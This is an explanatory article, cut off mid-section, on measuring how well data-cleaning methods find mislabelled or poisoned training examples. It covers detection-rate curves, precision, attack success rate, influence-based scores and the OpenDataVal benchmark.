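# Measuring data-cleaning methods: corrupted data found for a given inspection budget, and attack success after filtering

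## What data-cleaning methods do and what can be measured

In machine learning, data cleaning means finding faulty examples in a training set and correcting or removing them before a model learns from them. An example is usually an input paired with a label, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it or an email marked "spam". Some pairs are wrong because an annotator made a mistake or because an attacker planted them to change how the trained model behaves. People can't check every example in a training set of several million, so researchers have developed methods that automatically pick out the most suspicious ones. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, calls this data sanitization and distinguishes it from defences that modify the learning algorithm or the model.

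Suppose an attacker planted 100 of the 10,000 examples in a training set, a poison rate of 1%. A cleaning method gives every example a suspicion score, and its users select the 500 highest-scoring examples, an inspection budget of 5%. Those 500 include 80 of the 100 planted examples. Whether that is a good result depends on what happens to the 500 next and on how much harm the 20 missed examples can still do.

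### Where the corruption comes from

A corrupted example is one whose label or content is wrong, whatever the cause. A poisoned example is a corrupted one that an attacker planted. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, list innocent sources of odd training data alongside attacks: measurement error, mistakes by human or automatic labellers, and examples that are merely unusual. Unusual but correct examples make cleaning harder for any method, because they can get high suspicion scores.

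Accidental label errors are easiest to find when they are rare and scattered. But *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset with 400,000 labels, found frequent errors that ran in the same direction because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. Common error detectors judge each label by the predictions of a model trained on those same labels. On this dataset, such a model learns the mistaken convention and assigns high confidence to the wrong labels, so the auditors had to establish the error rate by human review.

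The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs, targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify any input that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the simplest availability attack, label flipping, the attacker replaces correct labels with wrong ones, and may need to do so for a large part of the training set.

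Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images corrupted. They flipped labels by giving randomly chosen images a random wrong label. They created the backdoor by stamping a 3-by-3-pixel white square into the corner of chosen images and relabelling them all as class 0. On the digits, a logistic regression model scored 90.1% with clean training data and 83.0% with 20% of the labels flipped. With 20% backdoor poison it scored 89.8%, but it assigned 98.8% of test digits bearing the white square to class 0.

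So a drop in ordinary test accuracy can reveal flipped labels, but checking accuracy will usually not reveal a backdoor. It is not a reliable test for flipped labels either, because the random forest in the same experiment never lost more than 0.75 of a percentage point to them. These poison rates are also far above the 1% of the running example. The difference matters for cleaning because NIST observes that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and less well against stealthy poisoning.

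### Rankings and flagged sets

Some cleaning methods rank all examples from most to least suspicious and let the user decide how far down the list to go. Others divide the examples into flagged and unflagged.

Confident learning, a widely used method for finding label errors, exists in both forms. It uses a model's predicted probabilities for examples the model did not see in training. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. If a picture is labelled "cat" but its probability for "dog" is at or above the dog threshold, the method counts it as a likely dog. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how these counts yield a set of candidates for human review. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) instead used the scoring function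 of cleanlab, a software library for confident learning. The function gives each label a quality score between 0 and 1, which is low when another class looks much more probable than the given label. Subtracting this score from one gives a suspicion score that can be used to rank the examples.

Whether a method returns a ranking or a flagged set affects how it can be tested. A ranking can be scored at every inspection budget and plotted as a detection-rate curve, while a flagged set gives a single result at a budget the method sets. But to use a ranking in practice, a defender must pick a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on the poison rate, which a real defender does not know. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors of backdoor poison. One of them, SPECTRE, ranks examples, and the paper ran it assuming that the number of poisoned images and the attacker's target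 class were both known, so SPECTRE's results are a best case. The paper's own method, also called SCR, returns a flagged set but relies on a different kind of outside information, since it derives its threshold from a clean reference set of 30 trusted images per class.

### What can follow a flag

The cautious course is to have a person check each flagged example and correct any errors. This takes time, most of which may be spent on examples that were fine. *Wake Vision* (2024), which presents an image dataset for very small devices, used confident learning on its validation and test sets and checked the suggestions by hand. Of the suggestions, 12 to 16% were real errors. The paper reports that the procedure was too labour-intensive for the much larger training sets.

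Human checking also assumes that a person can see what is wrong, which is often reasonable for accidental errors. But in many attacks, called clean-label attacks, the attacker alters the image slightly and leaves its correct label in place, so there is no wrong label to correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons.

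The alternative is to delete whatever the method flagged and retrain the model on the rest, without human review. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes confident learning as working this way, with potential errors removed from the training data. Deletion takes little effort, but it discards the input along with the label. *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) argues against deletion because the model may still need the input pattern. It recommends sending the example back to a human, with the old label and the model's label shown together.

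In the running example, 420 of the 500 flagged examples are clean. If people check all 500, they waste 420 inspections but lose no clean data. A script that deletes all 500 avoids the inspections but also removes the 420 clean examples, some of which may be the rare cases the model would have learned most from.

### Four counts and the rates built on them

Every flag is right or wrong, and so is every decision not to flag. The running example therefore comes down to four numbers.

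| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Clean | 420 (false positives) | 9,480 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The measures in common use divide these counts in different ways:

- Detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate: 80 of 100 poisoned examples, or 80%.
- Precision: 80 of 500 flagged examples, or 16%.
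- False positive rate: 420 of 9,900 clean examples, or about 4.2%.
- Residual poison: the 20 poisoned examples still in the training set.

Neither precision nor detection rate means much without the budget and the poison rate. With only 100 poisons in the dataset, a perfect method that had to flag 500 examples would reach a precision of 20%, while flagging 500 at random would catch about 5 poisons, a precision of 1%. A precision of 16% is therefore fairly high for this budget. A small budget also limits the detection rate, since inspecting 50 examples can reveal at most half of the 100 poisons.

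Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is misleading here. The method in the example made 80 + 9,480 correct decisions out of 10,000, an accuracy of 95.6%. A method that flags nothing would score 99%, because 99% of the data is clean. The same problem appears in experiments by Yang and colleagues, who poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They used an attack called BPP, whose trigger is a barely visible coarsening of the image's colours. One detector, Confusion Training, found none of the poison and wrongly flagged 1.56% of the clean images. Another, PSBD, found 96.8% of the poison and wrongly flagged 22.8% of the clean images. From these rates, plain accuracy comes to about 97.5% for Confusion Training and 77.4% for PSBD, so accuracy ranks the detector that found no poison above the one that found nearly all of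 it. PSBD is not a good choice either, since deleting the images it flagged would remove more than 11,000 clean images along with 484 poisoned ones.

False-positive figures can also have different denominators. Han and colleagues report 35 to 51% "false positives" for their filter on CIFAR-10, which is not comparable with the 1.56% above because it is the share of removed images that were clean, or one minus precision. The running example has 84% false positives by that definition and 4.2% by the usual one, the share of clean examples that were removed.

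The detection rate is undefined when a dataset contains no poison, because its denominator is zero. *TraceGuard* (2026) points this out for its tests on clean collections of captioned images, where every removal is a false positive. A defender who does not know whether an attack has taken place has good reason to want a filter tested on clean data. TraceGuard, a filter for image-text data, did not reliably leave these collections intact. Yang and colleagues report that SCR removed nothing from three unpoisoned datasets.

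### What the retrained model does

The four counts describe the flags, while the remaining measures describe the model trained after acting on them. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of eligible test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the eligible inputs come from classes other than the attacker's target and have the trigger added. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. Accidental label errors involve no attacker, so only clean accuracy applies to them.

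Detection rate may not predict ASR, because ASR is not proportional to the amount of poison left in the data. The 20 poisons left in the running example make up about 0.2% of the remaining data. That may be too little for the model to learn the trigger, in which case ASR collapses and the missed poisons hardly matter. But if it is enough, a detection rate of 80% provides almost no protection.

Han and colleagues compared two filters on CIFAR-10 after planting 500 poisons among its 50,000 training images. They used a clean-label attack called Gradient Matching, which aims to get one particular test image misclassified. For this attack, ASR is the share of 20 runs in which it worked. ASR was 95% without a defence and 5% with either filter. Their own filter, SAGE, compares images with a handful of verified examples. It removed 897 images on average and caught 480 of the 500 poisons. The other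 filter, EPIC, removed 20,174 images and caught about 60.

EPIC thus found only 12% of the poisons while removing 40% of the data. Random deletion of the same amount would have caught about 40% of them, or roughly 200. Yet the attack failed as often after EPIC as after SAGE, so the attack success rate alone does not distinguish the two filters. EPIC may have happened to remove the few poisons that mattered most to the attack, or losing two fifths of the data may have disrupted an attack tuned to the full set; the counts are not enough to tell which. The heavy deletion shows only slightly in clean accuracy, which was 87.9% after EPIC and 89.9% after SAGE.

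ASR is also hard to interpret without reference points. Yang and colleagues retrained models on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of removal and averaged the results over their attacks. When they deleted exactly the poisoned images, ASR was 1.11%, presumably because a model with no backdoor still makes some mistakes that happen to suit the attacker. When they deleted the images SCR had flagged, ASR was 0.54%. When they instead deleted the same number of images from each class at random, it stayed at 93.56%, which shows that the attack failed because of which images SCR removed, not how many. ASR was probably lower after SCR than after exact removal because SCR also deleted clean images from the attacked class, and a model with fewer examples of a class is likely to predict that class less often.

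Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of backdoor attacks and defences, that precision and recall are unsuitable for evaluating training-data filters, because it can be sensible to remove some clean examples in order to remove the poisoned ones. They prefer attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. Their argument is persuasive when flagged examples are deleted and the model is retrained automatically. It is less suited to cases where people check the flagged examples, because their workload depends on precision. A low ASR against one attack also gives little indication of how well a filter would work against an attacker who plants more poisoned examples.

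In practice, a defender cannot compute the detection rate, which requires a list of the corrupted examples, or the attack success rate (ASR), which requires the trigger or the target. Researchers therefore plant the corruption themselves, most often by flipping labels at random. Hammoudeh and Lowd question how well these contrived tests represent real errors and attackers.

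## Flipped labels in a spam dataset: plotting errors found against data inspected

A short experiment in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, by Koh and Liang (2017), is the template for plotting recovered label flips against the inspection budget. The paper is mostly about tracing a model's predictions back to its training examples, and this is one of several demonstrations. The experiment uses spam filtering, where users supply the labels and make mistakes, and spammers have a reason to supply false ones.

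### The Enron experiment

Koh and Liang used Enron1, a public set of spam and legitimate emails, with 4,147 emails for training and 1,035 for testing. They represented each email as a bag of words, which records its words but not their order, and trained a logistic regression classifier. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415 of them. They then simulated a person who checks the training emails in a given order and corrects any flipped labels.

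The simulated person checked the emails in order of self-influence or training loss, highest first, or in random order. For each order, Koh and Liang plotted the share of flipped emails found and the model's test accuracy after the corrections, both against the share of training emails checked. They repeated the experiment 40 times, flipping a different random 10% of the labels each time. Self-influence did better than training loss and random order. The paper reports this result only as curves, so the size of the advantage has to be judged by eye.

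The detection plot counts every recovered flip equally, but a correction affects the accuracy plot only if it changes predictions on the test emails. Two inspection orders that find equally many flips could therefore give different accuracies, if one of them finds the emails that distort the model most. Koh and Liang had this in mind when they wrote of helping experts "inspect only the examples that actually matter".

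The accuracy curves for all three inspection orders also start and end at the same points, because checking nothing leaves the same corrupted model and checking everything gives the model trained on clean labels. The orders can differ only between those points, and if the flips did little damage, there may be little room for accuracy to differ. This is one reason to plot errors found as well.

Detection is also the steadier measure. The error bars on the detection plot, which show the standard deviation over the 40 repeats, were too small to see, as one would expect with so many flips. A person who checks 415 emails at random finds about 41 flipped ones, give or take 6, which is only 1.4% of all the flips. If Koh and Liang had flipped 0.1% of the labels instead, there would have been only four flipped emails, and finding each one would have raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points.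 Tests with rare corruption need many more repeats to give a smooth curve.

### Self-influence as a suspicion score

Training loss, the simpler of the two scores, measures how badly the trained model fits an example's label. For logistic regression, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. If the model gives an email's label a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives 10%, the loss is 2.30. A mislabeled email tends to have a high loss because most similar emails have the other label.

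But the model has already learned from the example by the time anyone measures the loss. If a flipped email contains unusual words, the model can attach weight to those words and fit the wrong label fairly well. Self-influence is meant to correct for this by estimating how much the loss on an example would rise if the model had trained without it.

Retraining the model once for every email would give the exact answer, at great expense. Koh and Liang approximated it with influence functions, a technique from robust statistics. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one example, which gives the rate at which that loss changes as each model parameter changes. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing the example from a training set of n examples moves the parameters by about H⁻¹g/n. Multiplying this shift by the gradient gives the resulting change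 in the example's own loss:

rise in loss ≈ gᵀH⁻¹g / n

The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking. Koh and Liang define influence with the opposite sign, as the effect of adding weight to an example. In their notation, the most suspicious examples therefore have the most negative self-influence.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains why self-influence should find mislabelled examples. If an example resembles many others, the model's loss on it stays low even when it is left out of training, because the model learns from the others. If an example resembles no others, the loss on it falls only when the model trains on it, and this is often true of an email with a wrong label. By the same reasoning, a rare but correctly labelled email also gets a high score. If many near-identical emails carry the same wrong label, each gets a low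 score, because leaving one out changes little. Random flips rarely create such groups, so they are a favourable test for self-influence.

For logistic regression the formula becomes simple enough to show how the two scores are related. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the label an email does not have, and let x be the email's word vector. Leaving aside any regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the loss is −log(1 − q), and the self-influence, without the factor 1/n, is

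q² × xᵀH⁻¹x

The first factor increases with the loss. The second, which statisticians call leverage, is large when the rest of the training data does little to constrain how the model weights the email's combination of words.

Suppose one email has q = 0.9 and a leverage of 5, while another has q = 0.5 and a leverage of 40. The first ranks higher by loss (2.30 against 0.69), but the second ranks higher by self-influence (about 10 against 4). The second email has the lower loss partly because the model adapted to it during training. In the Enron experiment, the gap between the self-influence curve and the loss curve shows how much the leverage factor helped.

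### The curve and its reference lines

The detection plot is a detection-rate curve. A method ranks the n training examples, of which a share p is corrupted, from most to least suspicious. For an inspection budget b between 0 and 1, D(b) is the share of all corrupted examples that appear among the first bn in the ranking. The curve starts at D(0) = 0, never falls, and ends at D(1) = 1.

A random order finds corrupted examples in proportion to the number checked, so on average

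D(b) = b

This is a diagonal line. A perfect order puts every corrupted example first and finds one at each inspection until none are left, which gives

D(b) = min(b/p, 1)

In the Enron experiment p is 10%, so the perfect line reaches 100% at a budget of 10%, or 415 emails, and stays there. The diagonal is still at 10% at that budget. No ranking can rise above the perfect line, and a ranking that is below the diagonal at a given budget does worse than chance at that budget.

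Precision can be computed from the same curve. The first bn examples include D(b) × pn corrupted ones, so

precision = pD(b)/b

In the previous section's running example, the formula again gives 0.01 × 0.8/0.05 = 16%. The ratio D(b)/b compares a ranking with random inspection. Here it is 16, so the person checking finds 16 times as many poisoned examples as they would by inspecting the same number at random.

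The slope of the curve at b, multiplied by p, gives the share of errors among the next few examples in the ranking, whereas precision is an average over everything checked so far. If correcting an error is worth 20 times the cost of a check, continuing is worthwhile until fewer than one in 20 of the next examples is mislabeled, even if precision is still much higher.

The random baseline for detection is the diagonal, so it needs no experiment. There is no formula for the test accuracy baseline, so Koh and Liang had to simulate random checking to learn how quickly the model recovers when someone corrects labels in random order.

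### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it. This area is closely related to a more common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). That curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves down the ranking. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

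The two curves have the same vertical axis and differ only in the horizontal one. Let F be the false positive rate at budget b. The examples inspected consist of a share D of the corrupted examples and a share F of the clean ones, so

b = pD + (1 − p)F

The area under the detection-rate curve adds up D over small steps in b. Each step in b is p times a step in D plus (1 − p) times a step in F, so the area splits into two parts:

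area = ∫D db = p∫D dD + (1 − p)∫D dF

The integral of D with respect to itself is 1/2, since D runs from 0 to 1. The integral of D with respect to F is the AUROC by definition. Hence

area = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC

A random order has an area of 1/2 whatever the value of p. A perfect order has an area of 1 − p/2, which is less than 1 because finding every error still requires inspecting a fraction p of the data. The highest possible area is 0.95 at p = 10% and 0.80 at p = 40%, so raw areas from tests with different shares of corruption are not comparable.

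Rescaling removes this problem. Subtract the random area from the measured area, and divide by the difference between the perfect and random areas:

(area − 1/2) / (1/2 − p/2) = (1 − p)(AUROC − 1/2) / ((1 − p)/2) = 2 × AUROC − 1

The share p cancels, so a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Credit analysts have long used the same calculation. They rank borrowers by risk, plot the share of eventual defaults found, and call the plot a cumulative accuracy profile and the rescaled area an accuracy ratio. *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems* (Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche, 2003) concludes that the accuracy ratio and AUROC contain the same information. The blog post *ROC versus CAP* (Data Science Confidential, 2018) gives the identity in the form above and credits its proof to Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche.

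The area under the detection-rate curve equals one minus the average position of the corrupted examples, measured as a fraction of the list. This follows from rearranging a formula in *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies* that computes AUROC from the average rank of the items sought. An area of 0.90 means that the corrupted examples are, on average, about a tenth of the way down the list.

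Some later versions of the flipped-label test report only the area under a curve. *Integrated Influence* (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images, and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) mislabelled 10% of its training data and scored a subset of 5,000 examples. Both call this area the "AUC", but its value depends on which curve is used. At p = 10%, an area of 0.90 under the detection-rate curve corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94.

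### A high area with poor results at small budgets

Suppose a method ranks all the corrupted examples alongside the most suspicious 10% of clean ones but can't distinguish between the two, so they are evenly mixed at the top of the ranking. A corrupted example then outranks 95% of clean examples on average, so AUROC is 0.95 whatever the value of p. The table shows the results for 10,000 examples, first with 10% corrupted and then with 0.1%.

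| | p = 10% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted examples | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clean examples mixed in with them | 900 | 999 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Area under the detection-rate curve | 0.905 | 0.950 |
| Errors found in the first 100 checks | about 53 | about 1 |
| Precision over those checks | 53% | 1% |
| Detection rate after those checks | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| Highest possible detection rate after 100 checks | 10% | 100% |

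At p = 10% the method is useful, since more than half of the first 100 checks reveal an error. At p = 0.1% about 99 of those checks find no error, yet AUROC is unchanged, the area under the detection-rate curve is larger, and the detection rate after 100 checks is higher, at 9.9% instead of 5.3%. The curve looks worse only when compared with the perfect line, which at p = 0.1% reaches 100% after ten checks.

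The area hides this because small budgets take up very little of the horizontal axis. The first 1% of the ranking can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Suppose a method ranks 100 clean examples first and all ten corrupted ones immediately after them. Its area is 0.9895, compared with 0.9995 for a perfect ranking, but anyone who stops after 100 checks finds no corrupted examples.

People who search for rare items in other fields have the same problem. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* notes that examining everything a classifier marks as positive can be slow and expensive, so it is practical to judge only the top of the ranking. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* computes the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 10%, and advises against comparing full areas when two curves cross. For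 the method in the table, this partial area is half of its maximum, which is a better warning than the full area of 0.95. But with 0.1% corruption, a false positive rate of 10% means 999 wasted checks, so the limit would have to be much lower to match a budget of 100.

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* calls complaints about the full area misinformed, at least in the screening of molecules for possible drugs. It argues that the full area varies less by chance because it uses all the data, and that, when averaged over many screening problems, it predicts early results better than measures designed for that purpose. It also concedes that a single area can mislead, and many tests of data cleaning use only one or two datasets, which is too few for much averaging. Where the budget is known, it is simpler to report D(b) at that budget, with enough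 repeats to show its spread.

### Harder flips and larger models

Spam filtering has two classes, so each message has only one possible wrong label. With ten classes, a random wrong label is often absurd, such as "frog" on a picture of a ship, while people usually confuse similar classes. To make the flips harder to find, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, trained a model on the correct labels and then gave 10% of the training images whichever wrong label that model scored highest. These errors are still planted, and people may also make mistakes that a model would score as unlikely.

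The paper used the test to evaluate TracIn, a method that estimates influence without the Hessian. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, and each step taken on an example lowers the loss on that example by roughly the step size times the squared length of its gradient. TracIn adds up these amounts over several saved copies of the model from different stages of training:

self-influence = Σ (step size × ‖g‖²)

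Pruthi and colleagues trained ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The flipped labels reduced its test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. TracIn found more than 80% of the flips in the first 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and representer points, another attribution method, found less than 50% at that budget.

With TracIn, a person who checked 10,000 of the 50,000 images would find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, a precision of over 40%. The highest possible precision at this budget is 50%, because only 5,000 labels are wrong. Precision was below 25% for the other methods, and random checking would give 10%. The 40,000 images left after TracIn would still include up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2.5%. Correcting the labels found also raised test accuracy more with TracIn than with the other methods.

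Computing the Hessian for the whole network required too much computation, so Pruthi and colleagues applied influence functions to the last layer alone and restricted TracIn to the same layer to keep the comparison fair. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a network small enough to apply both methods to all the parameters, and TracIn again found more of the flipped labels. On CIFAR-10, scores from a copy of the model saved early in training found relatively more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from a later copy found more trucks, probably because the network learned those classes at different times. Scores from a single copy can therefore find errors more readily in some classes than in others.

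Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10% of those images, and trained a small network with two hidden layers. The first 20% of images ranked by self-influence contained over 80% of the mislabelled ones, compared with 20% for random order, the only baseline they mention. TracIn found about the same share on CIFAR-10 with the same budget and share of corruption, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because digits are easier to classify than photographs and random labels are easier to spot than plausible ones.

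Their paper also shows that influence functions can find errors without accurately predicting how a model changes when it is retrained without one example, which is what they are supposed to predict. In a network of this kind on MNIST, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of −0.55 with the changes after retraining from scratch. They had a correlation of 0.98 with the effect of removing the example while holding the model close to its current parameters and predictions. Bae and colleagues used scores based on this second effect for their 80% figure, and report that influence functions performed similarly. A high detection-rate curve, though good evidence that a score finds flipped labels, is therefore weak evidence that the score measures the effect of retraining without an example.

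### Why training loss is a necessary baseline

Any score that is even loosely related to label errors will rise above the diagonal, so beating random order is little evidence that a complicated method is worth using. Training loss is a much harder baseline to beat, and self-influence partly measures the same thing. In logistic regression, the two differ only by the leverage factor. For TracIn applied to the last layer of a network, the squared gradient is the squared error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the squared size of the layer's inputs (plus a constant for the bias terms), and that error grows as the model gives less probability to the label. If self-influence is reported without training loss for comparison, a good result could come entirely from the part the two share.

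Loss also takes far less computation than self-influence, since it needs only one pass of each example through the trained model. Exact influence functions require building and inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Koh and Liang avoid this with an approximation whose slowest step runs once per test example, with the result reused across the training set. A self-influence ranking uses every training example as the test example, so that step has to run once for each of them. If loss finds the same errors, a person with a fixed amount of time and money would do better to use it and check more examples with what they save.

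Ranking by loss did worse in the Enron experiment, so the extra computation was useful there. That result comes from one small dataset, a linear model and random flips, so it may not hold elsewhere. Later tests often omit the comparison with loss. Pruthi and colleagues evaluated TracIn mainly against other influence methods. *f-INE* (2025), which mislabelled 20% of MNIST, reports a result only 0.05% better than TracIn's and 3.83% better than that of influence functions, and does not mention a loss ranking. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, claim that self-influence has an advantage over simpler scores such as loss, but they do not report how a loss ranking performed. They also changed 10% of the labels and began measuring at a budget of 10%, by which point a perfect ranking would already have found every error. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset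 Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) compared self-influence with both loss and gradient size on the related task of finding training examples that go against a bias in the dataset.

Another problem is that large networks can memorise wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 test of TracIn, the network reached a training accuracy of 99.6% on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The remaining 0.4% of images could include at most 4% of the flipped ones, so the network had learned at least 96% of the false labels. The loss on most flipped images would therefore be low by the end of training, and a ranking by final loss would probably perform poorly.

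Memorisation can hurt self-influence too. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) tested several methods on part of CIFAR-10 and observed that influence functions and TracIn, when used for self-influence, in effect measure the size of each example's gradient. Mislabelled examples can have smaller gradients than clean ones, and the ranking then fails. The paper reports better detection with its own method, which relies mainly on forward passes through the model.

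TracIn has some protection against this because it also uses earlier copies of the model, from before the network had fitted all the wrong labels. A loss ranking could have the same protection if it averaged each example's loss over the same copies, which would make it a fairer baseline than the final loss. If TracIn beat only the final loss, the reason might be that it used information from earlier in training, which a score that needs much less computation could also use.

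## The OpenDataVal benchmark: comparing methods at different inspection budgets

Koh and Liang compared three inspection orders on a single dataset, and later papers mostly tested a new method against a few others. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods on nine datasets with the same code. All eleven are data-valuation methods, which score each training example by how much it contributes to a model's performance. In data cleaning, the examples with the lowest scores are suspected of being corrupted.

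### Eleven methods and four tasks

Six of the datasets are tables of numbers, two are collections of text and one is the image dataset CIFAR-10. In each run, Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 examples for training and 100 for validation. The model was a logistic regression classifier. For text and images, its inputs were features from a pretrained network.

Most of the methods rely on a utility U(S), the validation accuracy of a model trained on a set of examples S. The simplest, leave-one-out, values an example z in the training set D as

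value of z = U(D) − U(D without z)

A mislabelled example should get a negative leave-one-out value, because the model does better without it. But accuracy on 100 validation examples can only change in steps of one percentage point, and removing one of 1,000 training examples will usually change no predictions, so many examples probably tie at zero. Duplicates make ties more likely. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) used a small dataset and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the closest training examples. When they added a copy of every training example, every leave-one-out value became zero.

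Data Shapley also measures what an example adds to smaller sets, averaging these gains over all sets of each size and then over the sizes. An exact calculation would involve every possible subset, so in practice the method samples them. Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf weight the set sizes differently. KNN Shapley has an exact formula because it uses a nearest-neighbour classifier. Volume-based Shapley replaces accuracy with a measure of how spread out the inputs are, so it ignores the labels. AME and the benchmark's version of influence functions estimate an example's effect from models trained on random subsets, some with the example and some without.

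DVRL uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, to learn a weight for each example. LAVA finds the smallest total distance the training examples must move to match the validation examples, and gives low values to the examples that add most to that total.

Data-OOB trains many models, each on a random resample of the training set drawn with replacement. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so with 1,000 models, several hundred never train on a given example. An example's value is the share of those models that predict its given label. This is close to the loss baseline of the previous section, except that memorising a wrong label cannot raise an example's value, because the models used to score it did not train on it.

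For two of the four tasks, Jiang and colleagues flipped the labels of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training examples, or added random noise to their features, and then tested how well low values picked out the corrupted ones. For the other two, they flipped 20% of the labels and retrained the model many times. They either removed the most valuable examples first or built up a training set from the least valuable. In both cases a good method makes test accuracy low. They graded every method against random values:

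| Method | Finding wrong labels | Finding noisy features | Removing the most valuable | Adding the least valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |
| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, KNN Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| DVRL | better | no better | better | much better |
| LAVA | no better | much better | better | better |
| AME | no better | no better | much better | better |
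| Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf, influence functions | no better | no better | better | better |
| Volume-based Shapley | no better | no better | no better | no better |

No method was best on every task. Only the three Shapley methods that use labels beat random values on all four tasks, but they were not the best at finding wrong labels or noisy features. Data-OOB was the best at finding wrong labels, but removing the examples it rated most valuable often hurt the model less than removing random ones. This is probably because it gives its highest scores to examples whose labels can already be predicted from the rest of the data, so removing them has little effect. Jiang and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they replaced logistic regression with a decision tree or a support vector machine.

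The benchmark does not include ranking by loss, so it cannot show whether the more elaborate methods are worth the added complexity. However, Data-OOB's good result suggests that simply checking each label against models that were not trained on it is hard to beat.

### Turning scores into flags

For the two detection tasks, Jiang and colleagues turned each ranking into a flagged set and scored it by F1, a single number that combines precision and detection rate:

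F1 = 2 × corrupted examples flagged / (all flagged examples + all corrupted examples)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is at most twice the lower of the two. In the first section's running example, the detection rate is 80% but precision is only 16%, so F1 is 2 × 80/(500 + 100), or 0.27.

F1 depends on how many examples a method flags, and none of the eleven methods sets that number. Jiang and colleagues used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to split the scores into two clusters, and flagged every example in the lower one. K-means starts with two centres, assigns each score to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its scores, and repeats until nothing changes. The cut-off is therefore halfway between the two averages, and depends on how the scores are spread out rather than on how many labels are wrong.

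Two methods that rank the examples identically can get different F1 scores this way. Suppose there are ten examples, eight of them clean with a value of 1 and two mislabelled with values of −2 and −3. K-means puts the two mislabelled examples in one cluster, and F1 is 1. If the −3 were −10 instead, the ranking would be the same, but k-means would put the −10 in its own cluster and group the −2 with the clean examples. The method would then flag only one of the two errors, and F1 would fall to 0.67.

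The rule also determines the score of the random baseline. K-means splits evenly spread random values into two equal halves, so it flags 500 of the 1,000 examples. With 20% of the labels wrong, it catches about 100 of the 200 errors. F1 is then 200/700, or 0.29, which matches the figure Jiang and colleagues report for random values on MiniBooNE, a table of particle-physics data. Data-OOB scored highest there at 0.65, and KNN Shapley was second at 0.53. Flagging every example would score 400/1,200, or 0.33, so a method can beat the random baseline and still do no better than flagging everything.

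For the same reason, a "no better" in the table's detection columns could mean a poor ranking or a reasonable ranking with a badly placed cut-off. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AME did poorly because its values are sparse, meaning many are exactly zero. Such scores are hard to separate with k-means, but so many ties would also make the ranking worse.

### Two clusters or three

In *Data Valuation by Leveraging Global and Local Statistical Information*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing the number of clusters. Their method, GLOC, adapts AME by assuming that values follow a bell curve and that similar examples with the same label have similar values. They changed 10% of the labels in five datasets, then grouped the values into either two or three clusters and flagged the lowest cluster. The table compares the average F1 of GLOC and Data Shapley over 50 runs.

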